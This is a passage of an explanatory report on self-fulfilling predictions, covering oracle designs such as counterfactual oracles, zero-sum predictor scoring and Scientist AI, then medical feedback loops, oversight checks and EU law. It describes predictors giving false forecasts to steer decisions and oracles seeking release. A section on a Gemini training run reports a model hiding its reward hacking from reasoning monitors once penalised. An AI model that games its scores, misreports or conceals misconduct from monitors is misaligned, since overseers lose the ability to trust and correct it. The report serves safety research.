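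Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, raises the more basic objection that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world. People who ask a question intend to read the answer, so the assumption that nobody reads it is false whenever the oracle is useful. An investor who reads the forecast of 6 wants to know what the company will earn now that the forecast has been read, and 6 is wrong. The objection doesn't apply to eclipses and matters little where forecasts have small effects. Where the effects are larger, readers would need to know the response function to correct the answer.

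Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe. A bare "yes" or "no" is unlikely to persuade anyone to release it. But people do read these answers, so the oracle can still favour one that makes itself true, such as naming a share that investors will then buy. Splitting a long answer between oracles can also remove this protection. Two oracles with 32 safe messages each can produce 1,024 combinations, some of which may not be safe.

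### Setting predictors against each other

A forecast often affects its target by influencing somebody's decision. Designers can try to prevent this by asking for a separate forecast for each possible decision. For instance, a doctor could ask how likely a patient is to recover under treatment A and under treatment B. Each forecast already assumes a treatment, so it can't change its own target by changing the doctor's decision. But the forecasts can still affect which treatment the doctor picks.

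Hudson gives numbers that fit this case. Suppose the patient has a 50 per cent chance of recovery under A and 25 per cent under B, and the doctor picks the treatment with the higher forecast. The predictor's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. An honest predictor leads the doctor to choose A and scores −0.693 on average. A predictor that reports 20 per cent for A and 25 per cent for B leads the doctor to choose B, and its average score rises to −0.562 because the result of B is easier to predict. The doctor never tries A and so never discovers the false report. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem affects every scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike. Under any such rule, a decision maker with a single predictor cannot always take the best action.

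Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and give each its own score minus the average score of the others. If the chosen action makes the outcome easier to predict, all their scores rise together, so the differences stay the same. The table shows what happens if the second predictor is honest and the doctor uses the more favourable forecast for each treatment.

| First predictor's report | Treatment chosen | First predictor's net score |
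|---|---|---|
| Honest | A | 0 |
| Understates A at 20% | A | −0.223 |
| Overstates B at 60% | B | −0.253 |

If both predictors understated A, each would have a net score of zero, but either could gain 0.223 by reporting the truth instead. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (a set of reports where no predictor could do better by changing only its own) the doctor takes the best action and all predictors report honestly on that action. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum contest guarantees this, so such a contest is unlikely to arise by accident.

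The proof assumes all the predictors know the true probabilities. Suppose instead that the second predictor knows nothing and always reports 50 per cent, and that the doctor averages the two forecasts. If the first predictor reports 20 per cent for A and 25 per cent for B, the averages are 35 and 37.5 per cent, so the doctor chooses B. The second predictor's score is −0.693 whatever happens, so the first gains 0.131 by misleading the doctor.

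The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. Hudson imagines a professor who asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant but not about each meal. A predictor could then influence which meal the professor chooses within a restaurant. Longer lists reduce this problem, and the predictors can search 1,024 options in about ten comparisons by repeatedly comparing halves. The method still suits a doctor better than a newspaper that forecasts bank runs, because a bank run depends on the decisions of thousands of depositors rather than on one person choosing from a list.

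Hudson tested the idea in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training deliberately rewarded predictors for influencing a simulated decision maker's choice of action. Ordinary predictors became more accurate about the actions the decision maker took but less accurate about all eight actions overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose and the results continued to improve. Zero-sum scoring also reduced manipulation in predictors that had already learned it.

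### Training on a fixed record

The Scientist AI proposal focuses on how developers train a predictor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) set out the plan, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gave it a mathematical form. The main part of the proposal is a Predictor that takes a statement, such as a claim about rain in Montreal on a certain day, and returns the probability that it is true.

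Developers would first sort the training data. Direct measurements, the results of computations and mathematical proofs would count as facts. Almost everything else would be recorded as something somebody said, which should keep the Predictor from imitating the goals and flattery in human writing. The Predictor would then be trained only to match the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives from this fixed dataset and a starting weight for each possible explanation. Shorter explanations start with more weight, so needing ten extra bits to encode a hidden goal makes a theory's starting weight 1,024 times smaller.

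The central requirement, consequence-invariance, is that nothing in training may reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause. This rules out training on real-world results and choosing among saved versions by their errors after release. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, where Bengio and several co-authors work, gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. Training under this requirement would never reward accuracy gained this way. The Predictor should still learn to forecast the effects of answers, including its own, because people may ask about them.

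Bengio and colleagues define the requirement mathematically by swapping possible futures that look equally likely given the past. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same when the questions are relabelled to match the swap. In one of their examples, a point moves one step left or right at a time, and if the Predictor announces a probability between 25 and 75 per cent that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the true probability. A Predictor could steer the point towards +10 by announcing 70 per cent everywhere below +10 and 30 per cent everywhere above it. But left and right are mirror images here, so a consequence-invariant Predictor that announces 70 per cent at −5 has to announce 30 per cent at +5, which pushes the point away from +10. The requirement does not prevent steering towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

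The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries exist, and it is hard to verify from a system's behaviour. It also applies only within a single training run. The effects of a Predictor's answers may enter the dataset for a later run as ordinary records. The next Predictor would then learn from a world the previous one helped to shape, so a feedback loop remains even though neither run rewards influence.

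A separate program, called the Scaffold, controls what people see. Before releasing an answer, it uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the risk of harms the designers have listed. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55 per cent chance of working but estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the Scaffold withholds it.

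If an answer could affect the outcome it predicts, the Scaffold looks for a forecast that the Predictor would still make after taking that forecast's release into account. When several forecasts qualify, the Scaffold chooses by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest risk of harm. In the bank-run example, that criterion would favour the 10 per cent forecast over the 90 per cent one. If no forecast qualifies, the Scaffold can release the one that comes closest.

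In 2025, Bengio and colleagues also suggested asking the Predictor to suppose that its output has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it immediately. This resembles the counterfactual oracle but doesn't require actually erasing any answers. The method fails if the supposition contradicts the data, because the condition then has probability zero and any answer satisfies the training target. A system with hidden goals could then choose answers that serve those goals.

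### How strong is the Scientist AI guarantee?

Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even with the Scaffold's checks, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than an agreed amount. They group all possible Predictors by how far they are from the training target. Before training, some share of each group is dangerous. Their theorem states that the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most

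(largest dangerous share in any group) × (largest factor by which training can raise that share).

If the share were one in a billion and training could raise it at most a thousandfold, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, so the safety case depends on those two numbers. Nobody can calculate either one directly. The argument for a small dangerous share is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. For example, a chatbot might seriously harm 100 users only if the Predictor wrongly approved 100 messages to each of them. If each of those 10,000 errors independently had a 1 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of all of them occurring would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

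Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. The illustration does depend heavily on independence, though, because one mistaken belief about what harms patients could cause all 10,000 errors at once. Researchers could search for dangerous Predictors and show that their share is too large, but failing to find any would not prove that it is small. The argument that training would not raise the share much relies on consequence-invariance, which removes any direct reward for causing harm. An accidental link between danger and a good fit to the data could still raise it.

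The guarantee covers only harmful goals that arise within the Predictor. It does not cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, deceptive queries, or agents that developers build around the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues also leave open whether several Predictors would be safe together, and whether even ideal reasoning from the available data would identify every danger. They specify what the sorting of the training data must achieve but do not provide a finished method.

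### Reporting every answer that could hold

Heitzig accepts that answers influence people, since that is why people ask for them. He tries instead to remove the oracle's freedom to choose between self-fulfilling answers. In his main example, a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate if the oracle gave them. Without an answer, the company has a 0.4 chance of success. An oracle that picks one of the three forecasts is choosing the company's chance of success, so Heitzig proposes that it report a set of probabilities instead.

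It isn't enough for the result of announcing a set to lie somewhere within it. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} both pass that test, which leaves the oracle with the same choice as before, and the whole range from 0 to 1 passes for any question. Heitzig's stricter condition allows for readers who believe only part of the set. If f(C) is the probability of success after people adopt the set C, the report must satisfy

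C = {f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C}.

The set then contains exactly the probabilities that could result from believing all or part of it, or from ignoring it. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest such set exists. f determines that set uniquely, so the oracle has nothing to choose.

To find the set in the founder's case, one needs to know how people react to any report. For a single forecast p, Heitzig uses

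g(p) = p − (25/36)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1).

A set with midpoint m and width w unsettles people and pulls the result towards 0.4:

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

The search for the smallest set starts with no answer:

1. Saying nothing gives 0.4, so 0.4 belongs to the set.
2. Announcing 0.4 gives about 0.31, so that value belongs too.
3. Announcing 0.31 gives about 0.23, and announcing both values gives about 0.27.
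4. The search continues until no subset produces a new value.

The result covers the range from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. It never reaches 0.8 or 0.9, because forecasts that start below 0.8 drift towards 0.1. Heitzig also describes an even-handed version that starts with 0.4 and all three self-fulfilling forecasts. This version covers the full range from 0.10 to 0.90.

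The scattered points come from people's unease about wide ranges. Heitzig proves a simpler result for cases where the response to a single forecast rises smoothly with that forecast, and where a range never produces a result outside those its individual values would produce. In these cases, if the oracle may report only intervals, the smallest answer runs from the no-answer probability to the fixed point that repeated updating would reach from there. If people weren't uneasy about wide ranges, the founder would get the interval from 0.1 to 0.4.

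Such a rule removes the oracle's choice but does not account for the founder's interests. By Heitzig's formula, announcing the smallest set would cut her chance of success from 40 per cent to about 22 per cent, announcing the full range from 0.10 to 0.90 would leave it at about 41 per cent, and forecasting 0.9 would raise it to 90 per cent. The designers also have to choose between the smallest and the even-handed version before anyone asks a question, and Heitzig leaves open which is better.

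### Which design meets which aim?

| Design | No influence | No incentive to influence | No choice among self-fulfilling answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | Only after an erasure | Yes, if the judge is secure | Yes, because it describes the unread case |
| Joint scoring | No | Yes, if predictors share the same knowledge | Yes, if the list of actions is complete |
| Scientist AI | No | Yes within one training run, if the requirements hold | Yes for the Predictor, because the Scaffold chooses |
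| Set-valued oracle | No | Only with suitable training | Yes, once designers fix the rule |

None of the four rules out influence once people read and use its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking their low-bandwidth oracle, which has no protection against self-fulfilling answers, questions whose answers stay the same whether or not people know them. But questions about prices, treatments or new companies are often useful because people will act on the answers.

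Combining two of the approaches could meet the other two aims. Heitzig suggests training a Predictor only to forecast how people would react to each possible report, and having the Scaffold calculate the smallest set from those forecasts. Training would then not reward the Predictor for favouring one self-fulfilling answer over another. But only the forecast for the released report could be checked against a real outcome.

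## What can an overseer conclude from a model that looks accurate and stable?

Few models in use have such protections, so the people responsible for them, such as regulators or hospital boards, rely mostly on checks after release. The usual check is to refit the model on new data and keep the old version if the new one is no better. This tests only whether the model is stable, and a model can pass whether its deployment helped people, harmed them or made no difference.

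### A hospital with better forecasts and more deaths

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes how an accurate model can lead to harm in cancer care. The figures here are invented, because the paper's example has none. A hospital gives radiotherapy to 100 patients, 50 with fast-growing tumours and 50 with slow-growing ones. Six months later, 60 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second are alive. A model trained on these records predicts both rates correctly. Because radiotherapy has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 70 per cent. The next patients with fast-growing tumours don't get it, and only 40 per cent of them survive six months.

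Ten more people die, but the model's score improves. Medical researchers often judge such models by how well they rank patients, using a measure called the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. At first, 40 of the 70 survivors had slow-growing tumours, and 20 of the 30 patients who died had fast-growing ones. The AUC was therefore

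(40/70 × 20/30) + ½ × (40/70 × 10/30 + 30/70 × 20/30) ≈ 0.62.

After the change, the same calculation gives 0.71. The model separates the two groups better because the group with the worse outlook is now doing even worse.

The hospital also withdrew radiotherapy from the wrong patients, since fast-growing tumours respond better to it. If 76 per cent of patients with slow-growing tumours would survive without radiotherapy, withdrawing it from them instead would have led to two extra deaths rather than ten, but the AUC would have fallen to 0.59.

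### When does a rising score mean harm?

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before. They prove their results for a simple setting with two groups of patients, where doctors used to treat everyone or no one and now treat only one group. If the treatment never worsens anyone's chances and goes to the group with the better outlook, the model is always self-fulfilling, regardless of how accurate it was on the old records.

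Whether using the model harms patients depends on how doctors treated them before. If doctors used to treat everyone, using the model changes care only for the patients with the worse outlook, so a rise in the AUC means that those patients are doing worse. If doctors used to treat no one, care changes only for the patients with the better outlook, and the same rise means that they are doing better. An overseer who knows the AUC but not the earlier treatment policy can't tell whether the model is helping or harming patients.

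In simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even when treatment effects were moderate, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The simulations used no patient records, so they don't show how often such models occur in hospitals. But van Amsterdam and colleagues point to small cell lung cancer, where doctors do use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

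### Warnings that look wrong because doctors acted on them

Now suppose the hospital keeps giving everyone radiotherapy and uses the forecasts to give extra care to patients with fast-growing tumours. Their survival rate rises to 80 per cent.

| What the hospital does | Survival with fast-growing tumours | Deaths among 100 patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats everyone alike | 60% | 30 | 0.62 |
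| Withdraws radiotherapy from the flagged group | 40% | 40 | 0.71 |
| Gives the flagged group extra care | 80% | 20 | 0.50 |

An AUC of 0.50 is no better than guessing, and the 60 per cent forecast now looks much too pessimistic. An overseer who withdrew the model for poor accuracy would also end the extra care that prevents ten deaths.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays up. In the records, this looks like a false alarm. The models that prompt the most successful treatment may therefore appear the least accurate.

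Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how often doctors follow a model's recommendations. If accuracy falls while doctors usually follow them, the warnings may be working. If doctors mostly ignore them, something else probably explains the fall. Patients' reactions to a model can also affect its accuracy. Fybish and Susnjak describe a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital, so that staff can offer them follow-up care. A patient who knows this might exaggerate symptoms to qualify.

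### How updating a model can hide the harm

In the radiotherapy case, calibration is a better check than the AUC, because the model forecast 60 per cent survival and only 40 per cent of patients survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that was calibrated on the old data stays calibrated after deployment only if it changes no group's treatment, or changes treatment only where the treatment has no effect. Good calibration both before and after deployment is therefore a sign that the model did not improve outcomes.

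But the usual response to poor calibration is to update the model. The updated model forecasts 40 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, which is still below the cutoff, so they go without radiotherapy and 40 per cent survive. From then on the model is calibrated and stable, and an overseer who checks it again finds nothing wrong.

Balcarcel and colleagues describe a similar loop in an invented case about ECMO, an intensive care treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model gives a patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant a 9 per cent chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10 per cent chance, so he and similar patients don't get it. After retraining, the model gives such patients a 0 per cent chance. If ECMO later improves enough to save some of them, the hospital cannot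 learn this from its records.

A forecast can prevent learning even if it changes no outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change what happens from predictions that change only how it happens. Some patients who die after doctors withdraw treatment would have died anyway, but the records don't show which ones.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced, and looking for patients who received treatment despite a poor forecast. The radiotherapy hospital has no such patients if it applies its cutoff strictly. If doctors made exceptions for five of the 50, they would probably choose the strongest, whose survival would be weak evidence about the other 45.

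The simplest improvement is to monitor patient outcomes as well as forecast accuracy. The rise from 30 deaths to 40 is easy to find by comparing deaths before and after the model was introduced. It is harder to tell whether the model caused the rise, because a new drug or a bad winter could also change survival. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore prefer a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen groups of doctors and withholds it from the others for comparison. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that trials give the best evidence, but warn that they can take years, by which time the patients, the treatments or the model may have changed.

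### What equilibrium results offer

Results about stable models can still help overseers, first by bounding how much an update's error could change when it is deployed. The bound that let developers rule out untried coin models also applies here. An update's error after deployment can differ from its error on today's data by at most Lε times its distance from the current model. An overseer could approve the update if its error on today's data plus that amount would still be acceptable.

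This requires a trustworthy limit on the sensitivity ε, which developers can rarely provide, and cutoffs make that even harder. If the forecast for a group of patients falls from 70 to 69 per cent, the hospital withdraws their radiotherapy, and survival might drop by 20 points. A small change to a model can therefore have a large effect, so overseers need to know which decisions depend on cutoffs. The limit also applies only to the error, not to the number of deaths.

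The theory also gives overseers a reason to ask whether more than one stable state exists. The original convergence theorem rules out a second one when people's responses are weak and smooth enough, but a cutoff can break that condition. Suppose the radiotherapy hospital lowers its cutoff to 50 per cent. Patients with fast-growing tumours should now qualify, because 60 per cent of them would survive with treatment. But the model has learned from untreated patients and forecasts 40 per cent survival, so these patients still go untreated.

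A neighbouring hospital has the same kinds of patients but has used a cutoff of 50 per cent from the start. Its model forecasts 60 per cent survival for this group, so the patients receive radiotherapy, and 60 per cent survive. Both models are stable and calibrated. They also have the same average squared error, 0.20, because an outcome with a 40 per cent chance is as uncertain as one with a 60 per cent chance. An overseer comparing the hospitals on these measures would find no difference, although ten more people die in one than in the other.

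Testing the software in one stable state doesn't show how it performs in the other. An inspector who visited only the second hospital might approve the software for both. The second hospital could also move into the worse state after passing its inspection. If a broken machine stopped all radiotherapy for a year and the developers retrained the model on that year's records, the forecast for fast-growing tumours would fall to 40 per cent. Patients with those tumours would then go untreated even after the machine was repaired.

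To look for a second stable state before release, an overseer could ask the developers to train a copy of the model on records from a period without the treatment. If that copy would withhold the treatment from patients whom the current model would treat, the system may have a second stable state. If no such records exist, the developers would need a trial or an estimate of how patients fare without treatment.

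### When a measure used for oversight changes the model

Oversight can change what it measures, as in Goodhart's law. If a regulator rewarded hospitals for a high AUC, the radiotherapy hospital would gain by withdrawing treatment.

Language models raise a similar problem. Many of them write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct such as reward hacking, in which a model uses a shortcut to get a high score in training without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

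The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted on the web forum LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The training run was small and did not produce any model that Google released. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

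This could mislead an overseer. As a rough calculation, suppose there were 100 shortcuts at the start and the number rose by the same 26 per cent.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

Someone who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would see a fall of about 10 per cent, even though the total rose by 26 per cent. They would see an even larger improvement if they counted words about hacking instead.

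In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Developers can therefore read a model's reasoning without distorting it, as long as what they find doesn't influence training. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalise its models' reasoning. Keeping what developers find out of training takes more than removing one penalty, though. If they repeatedly discard versions whose reasoning looks suspicious and build on those whose reasoning looks clean, they may also be selecting for models that don't reveal misbehaviour in their reasoning.

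The model's reasoning was still informative at the end of the run, mentioning nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. How far overseers can rely on such reasoning depends partly on how well a model can control what it writes. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, was unusually good at this, but that nobody knew it at the model's release because the benchmark did not yet exist.

### What the law requires

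Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and take suitable measures against any loops that remain. Article 72 requires the provider, the company that puts a high-risk system on the market, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and use them to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

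The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Lawmakers postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, the new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring and education
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, which include medical devices.

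Until then, monitoring under Article 72 has few binding requirements to check. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

These rules might not catch the radiotherapy model. The sentence on feedback loops covers only systems that continue to learn, but the first ten extra deaths happened before anyone had retrained the model. Article 72 depends on the meaning of "performance", which the Act defines as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. An AUC of 0.71 looks like success if the provider says that the purpose is to predict survival, but the model has failed if the purpose is to choose the patients who will benefit from radiotherapy. A regulator could instead use Article 9, which requires providers to manage risks to health and to take monitoring data into account, to ask for survival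 figures.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues find a similar weakness in guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency. Both agencies recommend monitoring models after release but concentrate on predictive performance. Balcarcel and colleagues add that TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for reporting medical prediction models, does not require researchers to report how treatments prompted by a model might affect its later performance.

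The EU's Digital Services Act already imposes special duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, they must assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks of their services, including risks to elections, children and mental health, and consider how their recommender systems contribute. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find. Article 40 gives regulators access to data and lets approved researchers request data to study these risks.

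These duties concern effects on people and society, so a platform can't meet them just by showing that it predicts clicks accurately. Even complete logs may not reveal a recommender's influence if the recommender always treats similar users alike. Results from a platform's own randomised tests would be more useful, but Article 40 does not oblige platforms to run new experiments for researchers. Article 38 requires these platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. People who choose that version probably differ from those who don't, so they can't substitute for a randomly chosen holdout group.

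### Should institutions look for an equilibrium at all?

*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) draws on fifteen years of work on prediction in government to argue that public institutions should not treat a stable model as the goal. It argues that a model, the staff who use it and the people it affects keep changing one another, so the best model changes too. It therefore recommends "continuous institutional engagement, not equilibrium-seeking". It says an institution should ask whether a model produces better results than its current practice, and those affected should help decide what counts as better.

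One system was meant to reduce the number of people in jail before trial. Its developers compared it with the rule that court services already used, and found that it led to a smaller and more equitable jail population. The whole purpose of some other systems is to influence people. For example, a system that warns supervisors about police officers at risk of misconduct is supposed to change how the officers and supervisors behave.

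This approach would have caught the radiotherapy problem at once, because 40 deaths is worse than 30. But the comparison must always be with the original practice. A year later, withdrawing radiotherapy is the current practice, so a new model that also leads to 40 deaths looks no worse. A hospital that replaces its model every month also never uses one version long enough to measure its effect on six-month survival. Stability can therefore make measurement possible, even if it is a poor goal.

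In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (2025), Zezulka and Genin argue against judging a prediction by its consequences. They reason that a forecast chosen for its effects reflects its makers' values, so people who disagree about the goals cannot use it to settle their dispute. They also reject forecasts designed to come true, because a self-fulfilling forecast can make a bad outcome look inevitable. Fybish and Susnjak report a related warning from Khosrowi that letting values shape a model can damage its credibility, while trying to cancel all of the model's effects may lose real benefits.

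They propose predicting what would happen under each available decision. At the radiotherapy hospital, such a model would predict survival rates for fast-growing tumours of 60 per cent with treatment and 40 per cent without it, and for slow-growing tumours of 80 per cent with treatment and 76 per cent without it. Doctors who disagreed about how to weigh survival against side effects could all use these numbers.

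Ordinary risk scores can hide the effect of the care that patients received. Zezulka and Genin discuss a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients had done well because doctors had always sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that relied on the score might have sent them home, where more of them would have died.

Their other example is job training. Some officials want to save the best courses for unemployed people at moderate risk of staying out of work, because they think people at high risk won't benefit. Others want to help those at highest risk first. In Swiss records, Zezulka and Genin found that high-risk workers were less likely to get places on the most effective courses, although they stood to gain the most. Giving these workers priority would have narrowed the gap between men's and women's job prospects without raising long-term unemployment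 overall. This would have satisfied both groups of officials, but they could not have learned that from risk scores alone.

Predicting the result of each decision requires more evidence than predicting what usually happens. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that researchers need either large, detailed trials or records of every important factor that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If a hospital stops treating everyone with a fast-growing tumour, its new records contain no evidence about how such patients would do with treatment. To keep its forecasts of treatment outcomes up to date, the hospital would have to keep treating some of these patients, preferably chosen at random. Zezulka and Genin's proposal therefore requires some of the continuing intervention that De Unánue and Sobrino recommend.
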